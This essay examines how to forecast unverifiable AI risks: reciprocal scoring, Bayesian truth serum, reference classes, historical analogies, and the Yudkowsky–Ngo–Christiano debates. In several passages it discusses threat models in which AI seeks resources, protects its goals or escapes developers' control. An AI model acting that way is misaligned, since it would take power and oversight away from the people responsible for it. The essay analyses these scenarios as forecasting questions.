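Here f is the person's forecast and m is the other team's median, both in percentage points. If the other team's median is 3%, a forecast of 5% earns $84 and a forecast of 7% earns $36. The organiser can pay within days, even for a question about 2100.

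By the same algebra as for the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average value they expect m to take. So they report their true beliefs only if they expect the other team's answer to match those beliefs on average.

Forecasters might also all settle on a lazy answer. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each number is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody gains by switching alone. The organiser wants the careful answer but doesn't know which number that is.

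Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer survives under these assumptions:

1. At least one forecaster, say Anna, always does the careful work, and the prize is large enough to make it worth her while.
2. Bob and Charlie know that the group includes such a person, though they needn't know who it is.
3. Everyone believes that careful work would lead them all to the same number.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. But the first assumption already makes one forecaster honest, so the incentive only has to make the others honest too. The third assumption is hard to accept for AI, because in the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, AI experts and superforecasters argued for months and their forecasts of extinction were still far apart.

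### Two experiments

In June 2021 the team tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which differed in how people could win a $100 prize. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

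| Group | People | Basis for prizes | Error of best guess | Error of full range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Proper scoring rule (Brier) | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are group medians, in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasters pull its average up. Reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score on best guesses and slightly worse on full ranges. Both scoring rules clearly beat the lottery. On best guesses, the superforecasters' lead over the control group was more than twice the gain from either scoring rule, though they also spent about three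 times as long on the survey.

This is good evidence that people try harder when someone will compare their answers with those of skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence for using the method to forecast extinction, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. (The reciprocal group was incorrectly told that the superforecasters' scores would depend on one another's forecasts.) For a question about 2100, neither group's rewards can depend on the real outcome.

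The second experiment came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies. They had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately. Without that condition, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments tend to impose mandates when deaths are rising.

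The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to do the most, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to do almost nothing that year. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

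Only the forecasts without a policy change could be checked directly, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, with a 95% quantile of 300,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who expected tolls this high would probably have earned less by reporting them.

### Bayesian truth serum

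Reciprocal scoring depends on recruiting forecasters whom the others respect. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a method for ordinary surveys, known as Bayesian truth serum. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the formula:

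score = ln(x / y) + Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the respondent's answer and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part compares the respondent's own predictions, pⱼ, with the actual shares, xⱼ, and is zero if they match exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether they think the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%:

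| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who give this answer | 30% | 70% |
| Share predicted by people who say yes | 40% | 60% |
| Share predicted by people who say no | 15% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions | 20.1% | 76.6% |
| Score for the answer | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total for someone who gives this answer | +0.38 | −0.16 |

"Yes" scores higher because it was surprisingly common. People who think "no" still have a reason to answer honestly, because they don't know the results when they answer. They expect only 15% to say yes, and if they were right, "no" would score +0.05 and "yes" −0.15. This works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who disagree with it do.

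Frank and colleagues tested the truth serum by asking thousands of people online to flip a coin five times and report the results, paying a cent for each head. Honest reports of fair coin flips would average 50% tails. Respondents reported 43% tails without the truth serum and 47% with it. But they knew only that an algorithm would measure their honesty, not how it worked. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the scores made no significant difference beyond telling them about the algorithm. Much of the effect may therefore come from people believing that the algorithm could detect lies.

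*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test that comes closer to measuring whether the formula itself works. Respondents said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were made up. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up items.

The truth serum could be useful if, say, employees of AI companies were hiding their real opinion of the risk. But it rewards sincerity, so a sincere and badly mistaken opinion can score very well.

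### Which objections have answers

Paying people to match one another's answers can make them less honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid participants played a simple matching game over many rounds. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people who had no incentive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task in that experiment took almost no effort and that nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. It also shows how to set the payments so that honesty pays better than the alternatives, which can deal with much of this problem, at least in theory.

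Private knowledge is a second difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language can expect to score better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But with teams of a dozen, as in the COVID-19 experiment, that chance is 28%. If the information is about an unreleased AI system and each person has a 1% chance of knowing it, even a team of 50 will miss it 60% of the time.

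Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have a better answer. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every turn there is a fixed chance that the market closes, and the last person's probability, r, then stands in for the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

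except that the last few people get a flat fee. Suppose an insider raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If later forecasters find this convincing and the market closes at 25%, the insider gains 0.08. If they ignore it and the market closes at 10%, the insider loses 0.04. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so there is no reward for laziness either.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium here, but they assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed. These assumptions often fail for people who argue about AI takeover, because they start with very different beliefs and have read the same papers.

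Published medians are harder to deal with. Suppose both teams have seen a published estimate of 3%, and each forecaster also does private research that is about as reliable. One forecaster's research suggests 1%, so their honest forecast is 2%. But the other team has also seen the 3%, so if its research averages 2%, its honest forecasts will average 2.5%, and reporting 2.5% pays better than reporting 2%. The other team can reason the same way, which pushes everyone closer to 3%. If forecasters care only about the prize, they all end up reporting 3% and ignoring their research. If they care equally about the prize and the truth, the forecaster whose research suggests 1% reports about 2.3%.

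The model in the 2021 paper avoids this result by assuming that forecasters have only private evidence. In practice, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey after the COVID-19 experiment said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes the general problem that coordinating on an unintended signal may be rewarded more than telling the truth. The method fails if teams can guess each other's starting views, as Karger and colleagues accept in their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, and anyone can look up those views on AI risk.

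No version of these methods can penalize a mistake that everyone shares. The 2022 proposal also acknowledges this, and its main safeguard is to use people who have been accurate before. That helps if their accuracy carries over, but superforecasters, the usual choice, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Reciprocal scoring can get people to think hard about extinction and explain their reasoning, which is worthwhile. However, two teams may agree on 0.4% only because they have read the same things.

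### A vote share reported as a probability

Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In its first survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report and the announcement *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

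Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might see a 23% chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it came. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

A reader pointed this out, and the blogger titotal raised it with the organisers. By early December 2025 they had changed both texts to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers had asked the question that way because people may not agree in 2030 on which scenario came true, but the panel's votes can be counted and whoever predicted them can be rewarded. They noted that this was one question among many and that their main findings didn't depend on it.

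The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't correct the answers of respondents who misread the question. At least one later admitted to doing so, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages. titotal suggested asking people for their own probability of each scenario as well as their prediction of the panel's verdict. The organisers could then score the prediction and still find out what the experts believe.

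## Historical analogues and the choice of reference class

Experts who have to estimate a probability themselves usually start with past cases, which they can use in two ways. One is to draw an analogy, assuming that the new case will go the way a single past case did. For example, someone might argue that AI will take decades to change the economy because electricity did. The other is to choose a reference class, which is a group of past cases, and use the share of them in which the outcome happened as the forecast. If 5 out of every 100 young drivers in a city crash each year, an insurer can base the next young driver's premium on a 5% annual risk.

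Somebody still has to choose the reference class. In 2015 forecasters wanted to know whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Philip Tetlock's suggestions: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. The reference class problem is that each of these could give a different forecast, and forecasters can't tell from the data which one to use.

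### One outcome, three probabilities

Suppose the question is whether AI will start an era within 25 years in which the economy grows many times faster than it does now. We can draw at least three reference classes from history.

One possible reference class is recent American history. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), points out that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Those 150 years contain six 25-year periods without a jump in growth.

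Another reference class is the whole of human history. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides two million years of world output into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Output in the farming and industrial eras each grew about a hundred times faster than in the era before, so the growth rate has jumped twice in 80,000 periods of 25 years.

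The same history looks very different if we measure eras by growth instead of years. The hunting and farming eras each multiplied world output by a few hundred before a faster era began. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson estimated that the industrial era had lasted about a century, with output doubling every 15 years. That is nearly seven doublings, or a factor of about 100. Output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, so the industrial era has now multiplied it by roughly 200, which is about the scale of growth that preceded both earlier transitions.

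To turn small counts into probabilities, we can use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

probability = (jumps + 1) / (cases + 2)

It avoids calling something impossible merely because it hasn't happened yet.

| Reference class | Cases | Jumps | Chance of a jump within 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25-year periods in the US since the 1870s | 6 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 25-year periods in the last two million years | 80,000 | 2 | 0.004% |
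| Earlier eras in which output multiplied by a few hundred | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. Each class has an obvious weakness. Very few people were alive during most of the 80,000 periods, the American periods all come from a single era, and two cases are hardly enough for a class. Much of the 75% comes from the formula, which gives 50% before any cases are counted. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should extend the very long acceleration in growth or the recent stagnation.

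Much of the argument about AI and growth may result from the choice of reference class. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. People inside AI companies often predict 10% or more. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in the beliefs they started with than in their beliefs about AI.

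### Where comparison with past cases has helped

Reference classes work best when there are many cases and they go wrong in much the same way. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

In Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, the forecaster ignores most of the details of a new project and instead collects similar finished projects, works out how far each overran, and adds a margin to the new estimate. Consultants applied this to a planned tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The basic estimate was about £255 million, and the promoters had allowed £320 million. Half of the rail projects in the reference class had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%, so a budget of £357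 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million would have an 80% chance.

Edinburgh never built that line. The one it opened in 2014 was shorter than planned and cost £776 million, 42% over its £545 million budget. One tram line can't validate a method, but the class average would have been a much better guide than the budget. The method depends on planners continuing to make the same mistakes, and it can't identify which projects will go badly. Contractors who know about a generous margin may also find ways to spend it.

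Forecasters often have only a handful of similar cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined way to use them. Experts list all the similar cases they can think of, rate how similar each is to the new case, and match its outcome to one that the new case could have. Someone else then derives the forecast from the list, so the expert can't drop an inconvenient case at the end.

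They tried this on eight real conflicts whose outcomes they already knew. Experts using their unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts based on structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

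This is an improvement, though most of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% may also be partly due to the forecasters' first-hand experience of similar conflicts, which might have helped them with any method. Nobody has such experience of an AI takeover, so the procedure probably helps less in forecasting one than in forecasting ordinary disputes.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs how officials interpreted the resemblance.

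The officials had some good reasons to worry. Both of the virus's main surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation, so immunity to that flu would give no protection, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies from an earlier infection. Similar changes in 1957 and 1968 had led to pandemics. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had also noticed that pandemics came eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Using those two intervals as his reference class, he expected another around 1979.

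By March investigators had found 13 sick men and evidence that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, all at Fort Dix. They had found no spread among people anywhere else. But manufacturers needed months to grow a vaccine in eggs, so officials couldn't wait for the next flu season to see who was right. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when, as Neustadt and Fineberg recount, the government suspended the programme because of signs that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

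Officials had relied on a similarity between the virus's surface proteins and those of the 1918 virus. Those proteins affect who is immune, but the death toll also depends on how easily a virus spreads and how sick it makes people. The evidence on spread was fairly reassuring, since the virus hadn't got beyond one crowded camp. Laboratories couldn't measure how deadly it was, but experts believed that similar viruses had been the main cause of human flu throughout the 1920s without another wave like 1918. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims.

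Even so, a small chance of another 1918 could justify making a vaccine. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control at the time, still defended the programme thirty years later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Neustadt and Fineberg make the narrower criticism that officials committed themselves to more than they had to and made no plans to reconsider, when they could have ordered the vaccine and decided later whether to use it.

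The World Health Organization recommended waiting, which now looks wise. But Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes that advice to its members' limited capacity to respond, so the advice isn't evidence that the organisation had a better forecast.

### Vietnam, 1965

President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had to predict whether American troops could save South Vietnam from a communist victory. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) finds that the most influential comparison was with Korea, where the United States had fought off an invasion of the South in the early 1950s. The comparison suggested that intervention would work, but that going too far could bring in China, which had joined the Korean War when American troops neared its border. Khong argues that the comparison helps explain why Johnson chose ground troops and gradual bombing over a much heavier attack on North Vietnam.

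George Ball, a senior State Department official, had already set out the differences in 1964. North Korea had sent a regular army across a border. In South Vietnam, much of the fighting was against guerrillas who lived among the population, and the government kept collapsing. Ball thought a better comparison was the war France had lost in Vietnam in 1954.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that France had been a colonial power trying to hold on to its empire, with a weak government and a divided public at home, while the United States was in a far stronger position. These differences were real, but they didn't make guerrillas any easier to defeat. Johnson sent the troops, and South Vietnam fell ten years later, after more than 58,000 Americans had died.

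### Three tests for an analogue

Ball and Bundy could both produce a list of differences, so a long list proves little. It is more useful to ask what caused the outcome in the old case and whether the same cause is present in the new one. A large part of the American success in Korea was pushing an invading army back over a border, which had no equivalent against guerrillas.

The same test helps with growth forecasts. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) discusses three scenarios from Anthropic, in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, and compares the last to China's rise over a quarter of a century. China averaged about 10% in its fastest decades, partly because it could copy technology that richer countries already had. The United States has no such countries to copy, so China's example is weak evidence about whether AI could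 produce such growth there.

A difference between a new case and its historical analogues matters if it affects the process that produced the earlier outcomes. A tram's colour doesn't affect its cost overrun, but a fixed-price contract might. A forecaster who says "this time is different" should be able to name the step in that process that will change, and one who expects the same outcome should be able to name the steps that will repeat.

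The last test is whether someone chose the analogy after reaching the conclusion. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze, an economic historian, complains that people choose comparisons with comforting endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. He also rejects the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because stopping the AI boom might crash the stock market and cancelling the bomb would not have.

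Historians can sometimes check whether an analogy came before the decision it was used to justify. Sceptics have long suspected that Johnson's advisers cited the Korean War only to sell a decision they had already made about Vietnam. Khong replies that the advisers also discussed Korea in private, and that the analogy explains which of several military options they chose. Forecasters can guard against picking analogies to fit a conclusion by listing them before they consider where each one leads.

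### Hanson's eras and a counterfactual check

Hanson's growth eras need the same scrutiny, because they produce some of the most dramatic forecasts in this field. One of the models in the 1998 paper adds up several exponential curves:

Y(t) = Σ aᵢ × 2^(t/Tᵢ)

Here Y is world output, aᵢ sets the starting size of each era's economy, and Tᵢ is the time it takes to double. Each era's doubling time is about a hundredth of the one before. If the economy now doubles every 15 years and the pattern continues, the next era's economy will double about every eight weeks.

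Small changes in the assumptions move this figure a lot. The paper's abstract mentions a doubling time of days, while Hanson's June 1998 announcement of the work gave a range of one month to four years, with the change coming within about 50 years. Hanson wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" such a jump. In a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson also says the conclusion depends on the next transition resembling the earlier ones.

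Armstrong and colleagues propose a test for models like Hanson's, which extend a pattern without explaining it. They imagine changes to history that historians and scientists would find believable, and ask whether the model would still have worked. A different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years. The ancient Greeks might have had a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have had too little coal for its own. Any of these would have changed the dates and growth rates that go into Hanson's model, and therefore its forecast, without making AI any easier or harder to build. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the model either conflicts with what we know about history or depends heavily on accidents.

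Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does much better. It has survived several changes of technology, and it is hard to think of a small change in history that would have stopped it without also stopping industrial civilisation.

A defender of Hanson has some good replies. People can imagine many histories that could never have happened. Farming began independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which looks more like the result of a common cause than a series of accidents. The Greeks had steam-powered toys but perhaps no use for an engine that cost more to run than a pair of oxen. The check may also be too easy on Moore's law, since a large asteroid strike in 1985 would certainly have broken that trend. And if farming had started later, industry might have started later too, leaving the pattern intact.

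These replies make another jump more believable, but they give much less support to estimates of its date and speed, which rest on only two earlier jumps. The figures for early history are also mostly guesswork. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who has built such a model, doubts that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than verbal argument when the data are this bad.

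The same figures also fit a story with no separate eras. Open Philanthropy's analysis finds that the larger the world economy became, the faster it grew. In its simplest form,

growth rate = c × Y^b

with b above zero. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. That can't happen, so the curve must fail somewhere.

The long acceleration probably happened partly because a richer world could feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Richer people now have fewer children, which weakens the link between wealth and population growth. AI Impacts notes that machines able to replace human workers could change this. This kind of argument is more useful than the curve because people can use it to work out what AI would have to do to speed up growth, then look for signs of it.

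### Electricity, industry or a new species

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued against basing policy on extinction probabilities, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

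Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome and give no probabilities. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as long as there is no break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so they want to know whether testing can speed up too.

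The comparison with electricity meets the test of a shared cause for hospitals and factories, because they have to reorganise to use either technology. An important difference is that AI might do part of the reorganising, which an electric motor couldn't.

People who expect much faster growth prefer to compare AI with the farming and industrial revolutions. Jones argues that AI might belong with them because earlier machines replaced only muscle or a few narrow mental skills, which made human intelligence more valuable, while AI might eventually do every mental task. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, even the Industrial Revolution is too mild a comparison, because people could switch to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and it isn't clear what they would switch to if AI took over mental work too.

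Jones expects something between the extremes, because slow tasks hold back fast ones. If machines did 90% of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Growth could still pass 5% a year once machines could do nearly everything. (Jones has since joined Anthropic, after finishing the paper.)

People who worry about an AI takeover often compare AI to a new species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. If AI became more intelligent than humans, our survival might depend on AI in the same way.

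Comparing AI's effect on people with people's effect on other animals suggests a possible cause, that greater intelligence brings power, but it is a poor source of probabilities. Many large animals died out after people arrived, while rats and pigeons thrived, so the extinction rate depends on which animals one counts. AI developers also design and test their systems and decide whether to switch them on, which gorillas could not do with people. How much that difference matters depends on whether developers can control what they build, which is the question in dispute.

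Critics of superintelligence forecasts sometimes attack the idea's origins. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces today's debate about superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s. An idea that came from fiction can still be right, but its origin is a reason to check whether the evidence came before the conclusion.

The electricity and gorilla comparisons are compatible. Hospitals could take thirty years to make full use of AI, and an AI could still escape its developers' control in the meantime, because that wouldn't depend on hospitals being ready.

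## Drawing near-term tests from long-term arguments

An argument about 2100 usually also implies something about the next few years. Anyone who expects AI to escape human control must think that current methods of control have weaknesses, and researchers can look for those weaknesses now. But finding a weakness supports the argument only if people who reject the argument expected a different result.

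### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference an observation should make. It is simplest with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. If H is the statement that the argument is right and E is the observation, then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the observation is if the argument is right with how likely it is if the argument is wrong. Suppose a reader gives a takeover argument a 20% chance of being right and considers two invented predictions:

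| Prediction | Chance if the argument is right | Chance if it is wrong | Reader's estimate if it comes true | Reader's estimate if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents will handle longer tasks next year | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Something most critics consider unlikely | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

When the first prediction comes true, the reader's estimate that the argument is right rises by one percentage point, because nearly everybody expected that outcome. The hardest number to estimate is the probability that a prediction would come true even if the argument were wrong, because the argument could be wrong in many ways. People in a debate tend to compare an argument with its weakest rival, and almost any progress looks like strong evidence against the view that AI will never amount to anything.

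For example, Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Five years earlier, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, discussed what AI might do before then. Ngo expected it to become superhuman at proving theorems. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with AI designing advanced nanomachines by then. The proof is evidence against the view that AI is incapable of original mathematics, but it hardly helps a reader choose between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for such a proof.

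### Getting a testable claim out of an argument

Few arguments about AI come with a list of predictions. Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to extract them. The reader finds the part of the text that observations could contradict, writes out the assumptions behind it, including ones the author never noticed, and looks for evidence on each. Anything the evidence doesn't settle depends on the author's judgement.

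Their simplest example comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that machines can't match human minds. A theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement about itself that it can't prove, and Lucas thought people could see that such statements are true. Nobody can test Lucas's conclusion, because it sets no limit on what a machine can do. But the idea behind it suggests the weaker, testable claim that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. Lucas also had to assume that a real computer program behaves more like an idealised system of logic than like a person, who copes with contradictions all the time.

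A hostile reader can abuse this procedure by extracting a silly claim and refuting it, and a friendly reader can extract one so mild that it can't fail. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version before checking whether it is true. They applied the procedure to five well-known predictions, including these three:

| Text | Testable claim | What it assumed | Verdict |
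| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dartmouth proposal (1955) | Ten people can make a significant advance in one summer | Tasks that people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, are easy for computers too | Plausible at the time, and very wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus, *Alchemy and AI* (1965) | The early successes will stall, and digital computers may be close to their limit | Nobody will find methods that overcome the problems of 1965 | Right about the stall, wrong about the limit |
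| Steve Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | AI systems with goals could, or very probably would, try to gain resources and protect their goals | Most such systems will resemble simple, single-minded planners | "Could" is nearly certain, "very probably would" is unproven |

The Dartmouth group had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and language looked like another one. They also had to assume that most of the human brain's processing was unnecessary, since the IBM 701, then a leading computer, had less than 10 kilobytes of memory. Their plan at least had a deadline, so its failure was quick and informative.

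Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. His mistake was to go from claiming that the methods he criticized would get stuck to the much stronger claim that progress would come from machines that weren't digital computers. Confirming the weaker claim in 1975 would have given people little reason to believe the stronger one.

Someone also has to decide whether a prediction came true. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements for nine volunteers to grade. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true. In his own review, Kurzweil counted 127 out of 147 as correct, or 86%.

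### Asking Yudkowsky for predictions

Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe starts from expected utility theory. An agent that follows the theory multiplies how much it wants each outcome by how likely an action is to produce it, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks any AI that can solve hard new problems will plan roughly like this, and that people will then be obstacles to its plans.

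In an earlier round of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo objected that everyone already knew this, and that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen. The usual protection against that mistake is to make predictions in advance.

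Yudkowsky compared this to refusing evolutionary psychology any credit for the fact that people enjoy sex, just because it is obvious. Bayes' rule partly supports him, since the formula is the same whether an observation came before or after the theory. But the formula needs an honest estimate of how likely the observation was under the theory, and few people can give one once they know the answer. A familiar fact also has a likelihood ratio near 1 if every other theory of human behaviour predicts it too.

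The two also discussed a forecast that had gone badly, Yudkowsky's argument that AI would become extremely powerful by improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had missed how far AI could get simply by using more computing power. He thought the argument was correct but about the wrong subject, because self-improvement was only meant to explain what happens once AI is already very capable. Ngo answered that forecasting with such an argument also requires assuming that nothing else will happen first, and that this assumption had been false. Other forecasts that rely on the same unstated assumption could fail for the same reason.

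When Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for an outcome his view ruled out, Yudkowsky said it was mainly AI reaching a stage where it greatly boosts the economy and then staying there for ten years. That prediction can be tested, but it will take years. He also said that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale or in commercial service. Two months later he withdrew this as "incautiously put" and replaced "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the original prediction was wrong, but no outcome could show that the revised statement was wrong, because it only describes what would not surprise him.

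Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual transition, had the same difficulty. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected fairly normal growth until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything that would resolve by 2025. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying that people with Christiano's views were "caught flat-footed" by recent events, which makes sense only if Yudkowsky's view had predicted those events better.

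Christiano and Yudkowsky found very little to bet on. Both expected coding assistants to keep getting better, for example. Christiano forecast that competitors would erode the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips, and Yudkowsky agreed that readers should give credit to anyone who beat the stock market. Nvidia's profit margins have since risen. That counts against Christiano's understanding of the chip industry, but has little to do with whether AI will take over gradually.

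### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky replied that his confident claims concern what happens after AI has become far more capable and "the turbulence subsides". A theory can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, just as anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without predicting a single move. A commenter in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a discussion of these debates, points out that it is easy to predict that apples sold will equal apples bought, but much harder to predict their price. People who reason this way can be sure about some things and still have no useful predictions about the things their opponents want to bet on.

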